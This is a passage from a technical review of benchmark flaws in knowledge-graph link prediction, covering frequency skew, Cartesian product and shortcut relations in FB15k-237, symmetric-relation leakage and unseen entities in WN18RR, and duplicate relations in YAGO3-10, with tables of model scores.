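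The baseline does badly on the head query for the same triple, (?, gender, male). It counts how often each entity occurs as a head of the gender relation, then crosses out the men whose gender is in the training set. This leaves the women, each with a count of one. The right man has a count of zero because his only gender triple is in the test set, so the baseline ranks all of these women above him. Skew makes one of a triple's two queries easy and may leave the other almost impossible, and an average over both doesn't show this difference.

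Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?*, give an example in which trained models behave like the baseline. One relation in FB15k-237 states the currency of a film's budget. The tail is the US dollar in 1,164 of 1,210 training triples and in 146 of 151 test triples. The models they examined always ranked the dollar first when it was the answer, and never found the answer for the other five films. Their Hits@1 on these tail queries is 96.7%, the same as that of a program that always answers "US dollar".

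### Fixed sets and Cartesian products

Safavi and Koutra's second kind of relation connects entities to a fixed set of values, such as places to the months of their climate data. These relations account for about 12.7% of FB15k-237's test queries.

The filtered ranking makes such a relation trivial to predict. Suppose the training set contains ten of Tokyo's months, and the test set contains January and July. When January is the answer, the tester removes the other eleven months from the candidates because they complete known triples, which leaves January as the only month. Any model that ranks months above the other 14,529 entities then ranks January first, whatever order it puts the months in. The head query (?, month, January) is just as easy, because the tester removes all the other destinations. Unlike skew, a fixed set of tails that every head shares can make both directions easy.

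Akrami and colleagues give a formal test for this pattern. Let S be the set of all heads of a relation r, O the set of all its tails, and |r| its number of triples. They call r a Cartesian product relation if

|r| / (|S| × |O|) > 0.8.

A relation between 100 cities and 12 months has 1,200 possible pairs. If the graph contains 1,140 of them, the ratio is 0.95 and the relation passes. The ratio is trivially 1 for a relation with a single tail, since each head must be linked to that tail, and for a relation with only one triple. Akrami and colleagues excluded the 3,568 one-triple relations in Freebase before counting.

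They found 142 Cartesian product relations in FB15k, with 13,038 triples. Three such relations were among the twelve on which ConvE had its highest MRR in FB15k-237:

| Relation | Triples | TransE | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games to medals awarded | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Travel destination to month | 60 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
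| Food to nutrient | 105 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Once a relation passes the test, a program can predict every missing pair without an embedding model. Akrami and colleagues tried this on nine relations in FB15k. For the modes of play that video games offer, the program's MRR was 0.80 and TransE's was 0.42. For the months, TransE did slightly better, scoring 0.90 to the program's 0.83.

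Strict Cartesian products can explain only part of the 12.7%. About a tenth of FB15k's triples are in its test set, so about 1,300 of the 13,038 triples should be in it. Even if all of these remained in FB15k-237, they would make up only about 6% of its test triples. Safavi and Koutra's category is evidently broader than the formula.

### Where the odd relations come from

Freebase stores a climate record as a mediator node, which connects the parts of a fact that has more than two. In one such record, edges lead from the node to Tokyo, to January, to the average low temperature of 34 degrees Fahrenheit, and to other values such as the average high and the rainfall. Freebase never recorded a separate fact that Tokyo has a climate in January.

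FB15k and FB15k-237 replace the node with a direct link from Tokyo to January. This removes the temperature, which differs from city to city. Models are instead tested on the link to the month, which is the same for every city. Akrami and colleagues attribute 60% of FB15k's Cartesian product relations to this simplification and note that predicting the temperature would have been the more useful task.

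The budget currency relation is also a shortcut through a mediator node, since its full name joins "estimated_budget" to the currency of a "dated_money_value". Freebase recorded the amount and its currency, but FB15k-237 keeps only the currency.

A mediator node with n neighbours can produce up to n(n − 1)/2 shortcuts, one for each pair. Rossi and colleagues, in their 2020 comparison of embedding models, describe how shortcuts make parts of the graph much denser, with many redundant edges, and change the meaning of the relations. A shortcut records only that something happened at least once. If an actor received two nominations for the same award, for two different films, the graph has a single link between actor and award, so nobody can reconstruct the original records from the shortcuts.

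### Scores without the easy predictions

Safavi and Koutra's percentages show how common the easy relations are, but not how much trained models gain from them. Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo measured that by removing predictions from the test set and leaving the training set alone. They looked for three patterns, defined here for tail queries:

- **Type 1:** more than 75% of the relation's training triples have the correct answer as their tail, as with "US dollar".
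- **Type 2:** a relation allows several tails per head, and more than half of its heads have the correct answer among theirs. If most people in the data speak English as well as other languages, "English" is a default answer.
- **Type 3:** the training set links the same two entities by another relation, and more than half of that relation's pairs also have the relation in question. In FB15k, for example, a TV programme's creator is usually also its producer.

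FB15k-237 has no type 3 predictions, as expected from its construction. Type 1 covers 4.4% of its predictions, type 2 covers 5.5%, and together they cover 9.8%.

| Model | MRR, all predictions | MRR, without the 9.8% |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.367 | 0.306 |
| InteractE | 0.355 | 0.293 |
| AnyBURL (rule-based) | 0.353 | 0.290 |
| TuckER | 0.352 | 0.290 |
| HAKE | 0.347 | 0.289 |
| TransE | 0.310 | 0.249 |
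| CrossE | 0.298 | 0.233 |
| RSN | 0.280 | 0.214 |
| CapsE | 0.160 | 0.108 |

These figures imply that ComplEx had an MRR of about 0.93 on the removed predictions and TransE about 0.87. The removed predictions made up a tenth of the test and supplied a quarter of ComplEx's score. The rule-based model AnyBURL gained as much as the embedding models, so Rossi and colleagues conclude that the cause is the data and not the learning method.

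The models stay in the same order, and each score falls by between 0.05 and 0.07, so the easy predictions raise all scores by about the same amount. The inverse triples in FB15k did more harm because some models could exploit them much better than others, and removing them reversed rankings. On this evidence, FB15k-237 exaggerates how well models perform but can still show which one performs better.

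But the "cleaned" scores are probably too low, because a prediction counts as type 1, and is removed, only if the common answer is correct. The procedure removes the 146 films with dollar budgets and keeps the five others. On the tail queries that remain for this relation, the dollar is always wrong, so a model that sensibly ranks it first can't get an MRR above 0.5. Likewise, the procedure removes the tail queries for men's gender and keeps those for women's. Removing whole relations would have been a fairer test of how well models do when the answers aren't skewed.

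Rossi and colleagues also worry that many of the remaining test triples may be impossible to infer from the training data, even for a person. They planned to ask human workers whether this is so. Without an answer, nobody knows the highest score a perfect reasoner could reach, so an MRR of 0.3 might be poor or close to the limit.

### Is frequency a flaw?

Base rates are real knowledge, and a model that didn't use them would be worse at completing the graph. For example, if nearly all recorded film budgets are in dollars, "US dollar" is the best guess for a film about which nothing else is known.

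The defence depends on whether the missing facts resemble the test set. Rossi and colleagues attribute the skew to researchers building these datasets from the entities with the most mentions. The people in the Freebase datasets, for instance, tend to be American. But the films without a recorded currency may be the less documented ones, from countries where the dollar is a bad guess.

A high score may not show that a model knows anything about a particular entity, since a model can often guess a person's gender correctly just because most people in the data are men. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues tested more directly whether models can tell apart entities that all suit a relation. They asked models to separate true triples from false ones, which they made by replacing an entity with another of the same type (another film for a film) or of a different type. In their 2023 results on FB15k-237,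 accuracy with a replaced tail was 83% to 93% when the types differed and 57% to 59% when they matched, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The 2025 paper found the same pattern on larger data and concluded that models mainly learn which types of entity go together. However, its procedure makes the task very hard because it takes the false tail from the top of an embedding model's own ranked list, choosing the first entity of the right type that does not complete a known triple. Some of these "false" triples may be true but missing from Freebase.

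### Objections to deleting linked pairs

The other main criticism of FB15k-237 is that too many triples were removed. Toutanova and Chen conceded that, in a realistic setting, the two entities in a test triple could also be directly linked in the training set. They deleted such test triples anyway, to catch trivial cases that the overlap test might have missed. Akrami and colleagues object that this can discard useful evidence. For example, a test triple for a person's birthplace is deleted if the training set records that the person died in the same town.

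An experiment in the 2015 paper shows how useful such clues can be. Toutanova and Chen added links between entities that occur together in sentences on the web, labelled by the wording that connects them. About 23% of test triples had such a link. On these triples, the added links raised the MRR of the model with node and link features from 0.193 to 0.396. The best embedding model with the same text reached 0.243. A direct link from an independent source is good evidence, and FB15k-237's test set excludes all such evidence from the graph itself.

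Safavi and Koutra add that the deletion makes symmetry untestable. If the training set lists one person as the sibling of another, the reverse triple cannot be in the test set, since the two people are already linked. The test therefore can't measure whether a model has learned that "sibling" works in both directions. This is appropriate for relations whose reverse triples Freebase fills in automatically, but for others the test omits something a useful model should be able to infer.

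### Freebase at full size

Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues built larger datasets that deal with inverses and mediator nodes separately. They started from Freebase's final data dump and removed administrative data and metadata. They then used Freebase's reverse_property labels to keep one relation from each inverse pair, so they didn't need an overlap threshold.

Mediator nodes, which Freebase calls "compound value types" (CVTs), were harder to find because Freebase does not mark them individually. It does list 2,868 mediator types, so the researchers treated a node as a mediator if it had at least one of these types and no name. FB+CVT-REV keeps the mediator nodes and has 59.9 million entities and 134 million triples. FB-CVT-REV replaces them with shortcuts, as in FB15k-237, and has 46.1 million entities and 125 million triples. The "-REV" in both names means that the reverse relations were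 removed.

The table gives the MRRs from the 2023 paper. "Ordinary" relations link two named entities without a mediator node.

| Model | FB15k-237 | FB-CVT-REV, all | FB-CVT-REV, shortcuts | FB-CVT-REV, ordinary | FB+CVT-REV, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| DistMult | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| ComplEx | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
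| RotatE | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Models do far better on shortcuts than on ordinary relations. The 2025 paper suggests that collapsing mediator nodes produces patterns like Cartesian products, which are easy to learn. All four models score lower when the mediator nodes stay in. In most cases, more than half of the drop comes from the shortcuts no longer being in the test, since scores on ordinary relations fall by only 0.03 or 0.04 between the two datasets. The paper instead attributes the drop to the difficulty of the mediator nodes, which have few connections. The models still score between 0.77 and 0.96 on relations that involve mediator nodes, but these scores barely affect the overall average, so such relations must make up very little of the test.

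The large gap between these scores and those on FB15k-237 is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to the amount of data. But the new datasets also use a plain random split, without Toutanova and Chen's deletion of linked pairs, so a test triple's two entities may well have another link in training. The comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of filtering.

Easy relations also remain in larger datasets. The 2025 paper breaks down FB-CVT-REV by subject, and over 60% of the triples are about music. On the measurement domain, which includes shortcuts such as one linking the US housing department to thousands of places with foreclosure estimates, all four models have an MRR of at least 0.99. On books, three of the four score below 0.30. Many of the book triples give an ISBN, which usually occurs in just one triple, so a model can't infer it from other triples.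 RotatE's MRR is 0.90 for tails and 0.58 for heads. The paper recommends reporting results separately by relation, subject and direction, but it does not include a frequency baseline, which would show how much of the 0.80 comes from counting.

*Rule2Text* (2025), a paper from the same group on explaining if-then rules in plain language, extracted rules from both datasets and from FB15k-237. Collapsing the mediator nodes produced more rules.

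### Recovering a hidden relation

*Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues, September 2026) appears at first to show that FB15k-237's links are almost perfectly predictable. The paper tests whether a publisher can protect a sensitive relation by deleting it before releasing a graph. The researchers hid one relation at a time, such as the one between films and genres, and assumed that an attacker knows some of its triples. They then used a classifier to find the rest from five structural features of each entity pair: how many links the head and the tail each have, how often each occurs in a particular relation, and how many neighbours they share.

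In the first experiment, the classifier's average precision was 0.949, compared with 0.030 for random guessing. (Average precision is 1 if every true pair ranks above every false one.) But the paper defines the candidates as only pairs that already share a triple in the public graph, which includes the genre triples the attacker knows. The classifier therefore never has to find a link between two unconnected entities. The standard FB15k-237 test contains only pairs with no link in training, so the 0.949 doesn't measure how predictable those pairs are.

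The second experiment is closer to link prediction. The attacker knows the genres of 70% of the films and ranks candidate genres for the others. The top-ranked genre was correct for 74% of 563 films. The figure was 46% for award nominees and zero for a rare relation with only three test entities. These results are not comparable with standard scores either, because a film often has several genres and the study counts only the rank of the first correct one, whereas the usual protocol tests each genre in a separate query.

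The details suggest that much of the attack's success comes from frequency. Bouguerra and colleagues sorted the films into four groups by how common their genres are. Hits@1 was 43% in the group with the rarest genres and rose to 74%, 90% and 92% as the genres became more common. Ranking "drama" near the top for every film would produce the same trend. One of the attack's five features counts how often the candidate occurs as the tail of a relation. If that relation is the hidden one, the frequency baseline ranks its answers by the same count. Bouguerra and colleagues compared the attack only with random guessing, so their results can't show how much the other four features add.

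## WN18RR: a third of the test set can be copied through symmetric relations

Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR to replace WN18 after their inverse model outscored every embedding model on the older dataset. They wanted a dataset that no single rule could easily complete, and they recommended WN18RR for future research. It closed the leak between inverse relations such as hypernym and hyponym, but not the leak within symmetric relations, where a fact and its reversed copy have the same relation name. The easy points on WN18RR therefore still come from one-step copying, rather than from frequency as on FB15k-237.

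### How WN18RR was made

Dettmers and colleagues created WN18RR by keeping one relation from each of WN18's seven inverse pairs, along with the three symmetric relations and also_see, for a total of 11 relations. The number of triples fell from 151,442 to 93,003, and the test set shrank from 5,000 triples to 3,134.

The largest symmetric relation is derivationally_related_form, which links words of different parts of speech that share a root, such as "presentation" and "present". The relation verb_group links verbs with related meanings, and similar_to does the same for adjectives. WordNet lists these links in both directions, so the data contain both (begin, verb_group, start) and (start, verb_group, begin). Dropping one relation from each inverse pair cannot remove this duplication, because both triples use the same relation.

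Dettmers and colleagues write that they built WN18RR with the procedure Toutanova and Chen used for FB15k-237. The last step of that procedure deletes every test triple whose two entities already share a training triple, which would have removed the reversed copies too. But *How Does Knowledge Graph Embedding Extrapolate to Unseen Data* (2021) notes that WN18RR has no such restriction, so Dettmers and colleagues evidently removed the redundant relations and skipped the final deletion.

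### Counting the copies

Akrami and colleagues counted 30,933 triples of the three symmetric relations in the training set, about 36% of all training triples. For 28,835 of them, the reverse is also in the training set. Another 1,052 have their reverse in the test set, so 33.57% of test triples have a reversed copy in training.

That leaves 1,046 training triples. Their reverses are probably in the validation set, which is almost as large as the test set. If so, nearly every symmetric triple has its reverse somewhere in the dataset. This is consistent with the probability argument for random splits, since 93.4% of all triples are in training and 93.2% of the symmetric training triples have their reverse there.

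WN18's test set also had 1,052 copyable symmetric triples, but they made up only 21% of it. Removing the inverse relations to create WN18RR took out other test triples and left these in place, so their share rose to a third.

Both of the simple rules that did well on WN18 still work on this third. The inverse model has an MRR of 0.35 on WN18RR, with Hits@1 and Hits@10 both at 35%. Dettmers and colleagues attribute this score to symmetric relations. The overlap rule of Akrami and colleagues has a Hits@1 of 97.85% on the three symmetric relations and 34.8% over the whole test set. The latter is higher than the scores of TransE (5.1%), DistMult (29.1%) and ComplEx (34.0%) in the same study.

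If the rule gets almost nothing right on other relations, its two scores imply that the three relations have about 1,115 test triples. About 94% of these have their reverse in the training set. The rule gets nearly 98% of the 1,115 right, so it probably used the validation set too, as it seems to have done on WN18.

### Why TransE puts the answer second

TransE's very low score follows from its formula. If a relation r is symmetric and the training set contains both directions of a fact, training pushes the vectors towards

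h + r ≈ t  and  t + r ≈ h.

Adding the two formulas gives h + t + 2r ≈ h + t, so the relation vector r is close to zero. The first formula then gives h ≈ t, which means the two related words have nearly the same vector.

For the query (begin, verb_group, ?), TransE looks for the entity closest to begin + r. Because r is almost zero, the closest entity is usually "begin" itself. The evaluation keeps it as a candidate because (begin, verb_group, begin) is not a recorded fact, so the correct answer, "start", then ranks second at best. Training rarely corrects this error, because "begin" would have to be drawn from about 40,000 candidates when the program creates a corrupted triple.

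RotatE avoids the problem because it rotates each coordinate of the head's vector instead of adding to it. For a symmetric relation, applying the rotation twice has to lead back to the starting point, which happens with either no rotation or a half turn. With a half turn, "begin" and "start" can lie on opposite sides of the origin, so rotating "begin" leads to "start" and not back to "begin".

For symmetric relations, the derivation implies that TransE ranks the correct answer close to the top but not first. Rossi and colleagues describe TransE as inherently unable to learn these relations, which is too strong for a test that accepts any answer in the top ten. The table checks this using the Hits@10 figures that Akrami and colleagues report by type of relation, averaged over head and tail queries and weighted by the number of test triples. The "symmetric group" has 1,172 test triples and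 consists of the three symmetric relations and one other, evidently also_see. The remaining seven relations have 1,962.

| Method | Hits@1, all relations | Hits@10, symmetric group | Hits@10, other seven relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 5.1% | 93.3% | 25.7% |
| DistMult | 29.1% | 95.7% | 18.7% |
| ComplEx | 34.0% | 95.6% | 19.2% |
| ConvE | 39.2% | 95.2% | 23.7% |
| RotatE | 42.5% | 95.9% | 34.2% |
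| TuckER | 42.8% | 93.5% | 24.4% |
| AMIE (rules) | 35.6% | 93.0% | 1.4% |

TransE finds the copyable answers almost as often as the other methods. On the seven relations without reversed copies in the training data, it is second only to RotatE and clearly beats DistMult and ComplEx, as it did on FB15k-237. DistMult and ComplEx still rank above it on WN18RR overall by MRR and Hits@1, because putting a reversed copy first improves the score on a third of the test set. AMIE, the rule miner, does little except copy, as its Hits@10 is close to zero outside the symmetric relations.

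### What a score of 42.8% contains

RotatE's published Hits@1 on WN18RR is 42.8% (Akrami and colleagues reproduced it at 42.5%). RotatE leads TransE by about 38 percentage points in Hits@1 but by only about six in Hits@10. Most of the Hits@1 gap therefore reflects whether a model can represent a symmetric relation without confusing the two words it links.

RotatE's Hits@1 on the test triples that cannot be copied would be roughly 15% if it answered the copyable 33.57% of the test set at the overlap rule's rate of 97.85%. The copyable triples would then supply 32.8 of its 42.8 points, and the other 10 would come from the remaining 66.4% of the test set. Applying the rule's rate to all of the roughly 1,115 symmetric triples instead lowers the estimate to about 12%. Nobody has measured either figure directly. TransE scores 5.1% overall, so it would score at most 8% on the triples that cannot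 be copied, under the same assumptions about which triples those are. RotatE therefore seems to be better on these triples too, but by a much smaller margin than the headline scores suggest.

Scores for individual relations agree with this. *Convolutional Complex Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Demir and Ngonga Ngomo, 2020) introduced ConEx, which adds a small neural network to ComplEx, and reported the MRR of five models on each relation. The RotatE results came from an earlier paper.

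| Relation | RotatE | DistMult | ComplEx | TuckER | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar_to | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| verb_group | 0.943 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| derivationally_related_form | 0.947 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| also_see | 0.585 | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| instance_hypernym | 0.318 | 0.218 | 0.292 | 0.375 | 0.393 |
| synset_domain_topic_of | 0.341 | 0.226 | 0.266 | 0.344 | 0.373 |
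| member_of_domain_usage | 0.318 | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.213 | 0.318 |
| member_of_domain_region | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.267 | 0.284 | 0.354 |
| member_meronym | 0.232 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.171 |
| has_part | 0.184 | 0.143 | 0.181 | 0.171 | 0.192 |
| hypernym | 0.148 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.121 | 0.149 |

No model has an MRR above 0.4 on any of the seven relations whose inverses Dettmers and colleagues removed. On hypernym, the relation that gives WordNet its hierarchy, the best score is 0.149.

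The scores on derivationally_related_form are close to the share of answers a model could look up. RotatE scores 0.947, and about 94% of symmetric test triples have their reverse in the training set. Demir and Ngonga Ngomo also trained the other models on the validation set, and those models score about 0.98, close to the overlap rule's score. One would expect these scores from models that are right whenever they can copy the answer and rarely otherwise.

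DistMult scores a triple and its reverse identically, so a copyable test triple gets exactly the same score as a triple in the training data. DistMult has the lowest MRR of the five models on six of the seven non-symmetric relations, but it matches the newer models on the symmetric ones.

This also weakens one of the conclusions in Akrami and colleagues. They found that TuckER, RotatE and ConvE did best on the three symmetric relations, and suggested that the newest models might be particularly optimised for reverse triples. But the older DistMult and ComplEx do equally well with the newer training methods that Demir and Ngonga Ngomo used, so the difference probably had more to do with training than with the models' design.

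Overall scores look better when they aren't broken down by relation. Demir and Ngonga Ngomo collected MRRs of 0.430 to 0.482 for single models on WN18RR. The inverse model's 0.35 is a natural baseline for these, as the frequency baseline is for FB15k-237, and the models beat it by 0.08 to 0.13.

### Entities missing from the training set

The second flaw instead lowers scores. Rossi and colleagues report that 212 entities in the test set never occur in training, so about 6.7% of test triples cannot reasonably be predicted. An embedding model adjusts an entity's vector only when the entity occurs in its training data, so it learns nothing about these entities.

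Removing the inverse relations probably caused this. Suppose "sunflower" has only one link in the graph, to "flower". WN18 stores that link as both a hypernym triple and a hyponym triple, so when the hypernym triple is in the test set, the hyponym triple is usually in training. Dropping the hyponym relation removes the training triple, so "sunflower" occurs only in the test set. WordNet has many words with few links. According to Demir and Ngonga Ngomo, the average entity has 2.2 links in WN18RR's training set, compared with 19.7 in FB15k-237's.

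Researchers handle unseen entities in different ways. *Interpretable and Compositional Relation Learning by Joint Training with an Autoencoder* (2018) replaces an unseen head with the entity that most often occurs as a head of the relation in training. If the unseen entity is the answer, the method gives it a zero vector. Dettmers and colleagues instead learned one shared vector for all unseen entities. Two papers can therefore treat 6.7% of the test set differently, on a benchmark where the MRRs of competing models often differ by less than 0.01.

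Demir and Ngonga Ngomo measured the effect by removing the affected triples, which they put at 6% of the test set. Other papers report a slightly higher share, presumably because Demir and Ngonga Ngomo also trained on the validation set and so had seen more of the entities. The MRR of their best system, which averages two ConEx models, rose from 0.485 to 0.517. That is almost exactly the increase we would expect if the system had scored zero on the removed triples (0.485 / 0.94 = 0.516). They then published a corrected version of the dataset in *Out-of-Vocabulary Entities in Link Prediction* (2021). Scores on it are not comparable with scores on the original test set. The corrected version also keeps the symmetric triples, which make up a slightly larger share of its test set.

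Unseen entities are a problem only for models that represent an entity solely by its links. *MLMLM* (2020) describes link prediction with a masked language model, which is trained on text to fill in blanked-out words and can use an entity's name. Its experiment used new sets of unseen entities drawn from WN18RR and FB15k-237. Even without training on the graph, the language model did far better than random ranking, and training on the graph improved it further. For such a model, the 6.7% of test triples with unseen entities are a legitimate part of the test, and deleting them removes an advantage the model would also have in practice.

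### Is symmetry worth testing?

One could defend WN18RR by arguing that symmetry is a real pattern and that a model unable to represent it has a real weakness. The test exposes this weakness in TransE. Safavi and Koutra objected that FB15k-237 can't.

Akrami and colleagues argue, as they do for inverse pairs, that both directions enter the graph together, so nobody needs to predict one from the other. The counts support them, because almost all symmetric triples have a partner in the data, and many would have none if WordNet often recorded only one direction.

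The defence also doesn't justify how much weight symmetry gets. To copy the answers for derivationally_related_form, a model only has to learn that the relation works in both directions, yet more than a thousand test triples measure this. Reporting the symmetric relations separately would show whether a model has learned the pattern without letting it account for most of the Hits@1.

The defence is stronger for also_see. Akrami and colleagues don't count it as symmetric, while Demir and Ngonga Ngomo do, and the models' MRRs on it, 0.56 to 0.66, lie between those on the symmetric relations and those on the rest. This would fit a relation whose links WordNet often, but not always, records in both directions. The second direction may then be missing from WordNet itself, and predicting it would be useful.

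Another option is to keep both directions of a symmetric link on the same side of the split, as Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues advise for reverse triples. A model would then have to predict whether "question" and "inquire" are related without having seen the link in either direction during training. The match between scores and available copies on derivationally_related_form suggests that embedding models would do badly on this much harder task.

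### How recent papers describe the dataset

Papers from 2025 still present WN18RR as the repaired version of WN18. Hoang-Minh (2025), in *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, says that the makers of WN18RR removed inverse relations to make the dataset better reflect real link prediction. *Optimal Embedding Guided Negative Sample Generation for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (2025) says that WN18RR was created because of the inverted test triples in WN18, and wrongly credits it to the paper that introduced FB15k-237. Neither description mentions the symmetric relations. Hoang-Minh's dataset table also lists 40,559 entities for WN18RR instead of the usual 40,943. The missing 384 are probably the entities that occur only in the validation and test sets.

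*KG20C & KG20C-QA* goes further and says that filtered splits removed the leakage from both WN18RR and FB15k-237. It presents its own dataset, a graph of computer science papers and their authors, as equally rigorous. But by the paper's own description, KG20C is cleaner than WN18RR, because none of its five relations is symmetric and every entity in its test set also occurs in training.

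## YAGO3-10: two relations that record almost the same facts

When Dettmers and colleagues advised researchers to stop using FB15k and WN18, they recommended FB15k-237, WN18RR and YAGO3-10 instead. YAGO3-10 is a subset of YAGO3, a graph built from WordNet and from Wikipedia in several languages, and it keeps only entities that take part in at least ten relations. It has 123,182 entities, 37 relations and 1,079,040 training triples, plus 5,000 triples each for validation and testing. Nearly two thirds of these triples belong to two relations, isAffiliatedTo and playsFor, which link largely the same people to the same teams. As on WN18RR, a model can answer the easy test triples by copying a single training triple, but here that triple has the same direction as the test triple and a different relation name.

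### How far the relations overlap

The triple counts below come from *Rule Induction in Knowledge Graphs Using Linear Programming* (Dash and Gonçalves, 2021), and the overlaps come from Akrami and colleagues.

| | isAffiliatedTo | playsFor |
|---|---|---|
| Training triples | 373,783 | 321,024 |
| Share of the training set | 35% | 30% |
| Pairs that the other relation also links | 75% | 87% |
| Triples without a duplicate | about 95,000 | about 42,000 |

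Akrami and colleagues found that 2,561 of the 5,000 test triples have a duplicate in the training data. About 3,165 test triples use one of the two relations, so 81% of those have a duplicate. The rate among the two relations' training triples is 80%, nearly the same, as expected from a random split. Another 118 test triples have a reversed copy in the training data because three other relations in YAGO3-10 are symmetric (hasNeighbor, isConnectedTo and isMarriedTo).

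Every embedding model can easily learn duplicate relations. If the training set contains both (h, r, t) and (h, r′, t) for most pairs, TransE can satisfy both h + r ≈ t and h + r′ ≈ t by giving the two relations nearly the same vector. Duplicates don't force it to give the head and tail nearly the same vector, as symmetric relations do. This may be why TransE scores about as well as newer models on YAGO3-10, even though it scored far below them on WN18RR.

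### One footballer's triple

The test set contains the triple (Pablo Bonells, isAffiliatedTo, Club Celaya), and the training set contains (Pablo Bonells, playsFor, Club Celaya). Dash and Gonçalves use this case to illustrate the rules their program learned. The simplest is that if x plays for y, x is affiliated with y.

For the tail query (Pablo Bonells, isAffiliatedTo, ?), the rule returns every club that Bonells played for according to the training set. The tester then removes the clubs already recorded as his affiliations. If Celaya is the only one left, it ranks first.

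The head query (?, isAffiliatedTo, Club Celaya) is harder. The rule proposes everyone who played for Celaya, and the tester removes the players already recorded as affiliated with it. Suppose the training set lists 100 players for the club and 87 of them have the matching affiliation triple, in line with the average overlap. That leaves 13 candidates, including Bonells, all with the same score. If the tester breaks the tie at random, Bonells has a 1 in 13 chance of ranking first and an expected reciprocal rank of about 0.24. A copy in the training set is therefore often not enough to find the player, although it is enough to find the club.

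A second rule can help choose among the tied candidates. Bonells was also affiliated with Club León, as was another player, Salvador Luis Reyes. Reyes was affiliated with Celaya, so the rule infers that Bonells may have been too. For isAffiliatedTo, copying alone gives an MRR of 0.463, and adding this rule raises it to 0.582. For playsFor, copying gives 0.504, and a similar second rule raises it to 0.561. These four rules would give an MRR of at least 0.354 on the whole test set, even if they got every other relation wrong. The full rule set of Dash and Gonçalves scores 0.449.

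### Why the fault went unnoticed

Dettmers and colleagues checked YAGO3-10 for leakage by running their inverse model on it. The model got an MRR of 0.01, compared with 0.44 for ConvE. Its mean rank was 59,448, close to the average of about 61,600 expected from random guessing among 123,182 entities, so the model was guessing on nearly every query.

But the inverse model detects only reversed pairs, not two relations that link the same pairs in the same direction. A low score therefore shows that YAGO3-10 has few inverse relations, but not whether it has duplicate relations. Rossi and colleagues nevertheless took the score as a sign that the dataset should not leak.

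Adding a check for the same direction would not have been enough, because the overlaps of 75% and 87% are far below the model's threshold. That threshold depends on the size of the split and is 98.1% for YAGO3-10. Akrami and colleagues classed the two relations as near-duplicates, even though the overlaps also fail the formula they applied to FB15k, which requires both ratios to exceed 80%. A current library by Loire and colleagues lets users choose the threshold, but its default is 80%. If the library applies this to both relations, it will miss the pair unless the user lowers the threshold.

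### What the copying rule scores

Akrami and colleagues report a Hits@1 of 51.6% for a simple rule that copies answers between overlapping relations in either direction, compared with 46.2% for ConvE, the best embedding model in their study. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2020), in *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models*, tested a similar rule that ranks the copied candidates by how many links each has in the graph. Its Hits@1 was 24.2% and its MRR was 0.286, well below RotatE's 38.2% and 0.471.

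The likely explanation is that the studies handled ties differently. If every tie is resolved in favour of the correct answer, any test triple with a copy counts as a success in both directions, so Hits@1 equals the share of such triples in the test set. That share is 51.2% for duplicates alone and 53.6% with the symmetric triples, close to the reported 51.6%. Dash and Gonçalves broke ties at random. Hits@1 can never exceed MRR, so their results imply that the copying rule's Hits@1 is at most about 34% over the whole test set, even if the rule gets every copyable symmetric triple right.

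In the study by Akrami and colleagues, the rule miner AMIE also does better than the embedding models, with a Hits@1 of 55.8%. Its Hits@10 is 58.0%, and such a small gap would be surprising if tied players were spread over the top ranks. AnyBURL, another rule-based model, has a wider gap in the results of Dash and Gonçalves, with a Hits@1 of 38.1% and a Hits@10 of 59.8%.

The training set thus contains a copy for about half of the test triples, but copying alone doesn't beat good embedding models when the tester breaks ties fairly. The models must be using other evidence to rank the players, and some of it may be quite simple. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also trained a small model that uses only three-step patterns like the one through Reyes. It had an MRR of 0.322 with about 50,000 parameters, compared with RotatE's 123 million.

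The two relations still account for most of the embedding models' scores. According to Akrami and colleagues, RotatE has an MRR of 0.612 on them and 0.304 on all the others. Weighted by their share of the test set, the two relations contribute about 0.39 of RotatE's overall 0.50. Pezeshkpour and colleagues put the MRR of embedding models on the copyable triples at about 0.95, which is too high to be an average over both queries. These triples make up roughly half of the test set, so at 0.95 they would contribute more than 0.48 to the overall MRR, and none of the three models tested scores that much.

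### Removing playsFor

Akrami and colleagues made a corrected version, YAGO3-10-DR. They deleted playsFor and, for the symmetric relations, kept only one triple from each redundant pair in the training set. They then removed any validation or test triple of a symmetric relation if the triple's two entities were already linked in the training set. This left 36 relations, 732,556 training triples and 3,359 test triples.

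The table gives their results. Where they ran two implementations of a model, it shows the better one.

| Method | YAGO3-10 Hits@1 | YAGO3-10 MRR | YAGO3-10-DR Hits@1 | YAGO3-10-DR MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 46.2% | 0.542 | 14.7% | 0.204 |
| ComplEx | 44.9% | 0.530 | 14.3% | 0.201 |
| DistMult | 42.4% | 0.510 | 13.3% | 0.192 |
| TransE | 40.7% | 0.504 | 11.7% | 0.190 |
| RotatE | 40.5% | 0.499 | 15.3% | 0.214 |
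| TuckER | 40.7% | 0.496 | 14.8% | 0.207 |

Every model's MRR falls by more than half. RotatE and TuckER move from the bottom of the table to the top, but the gaps between models on YAGO3-10-DR are small, and the researchers do not report tuning them for this dataset.

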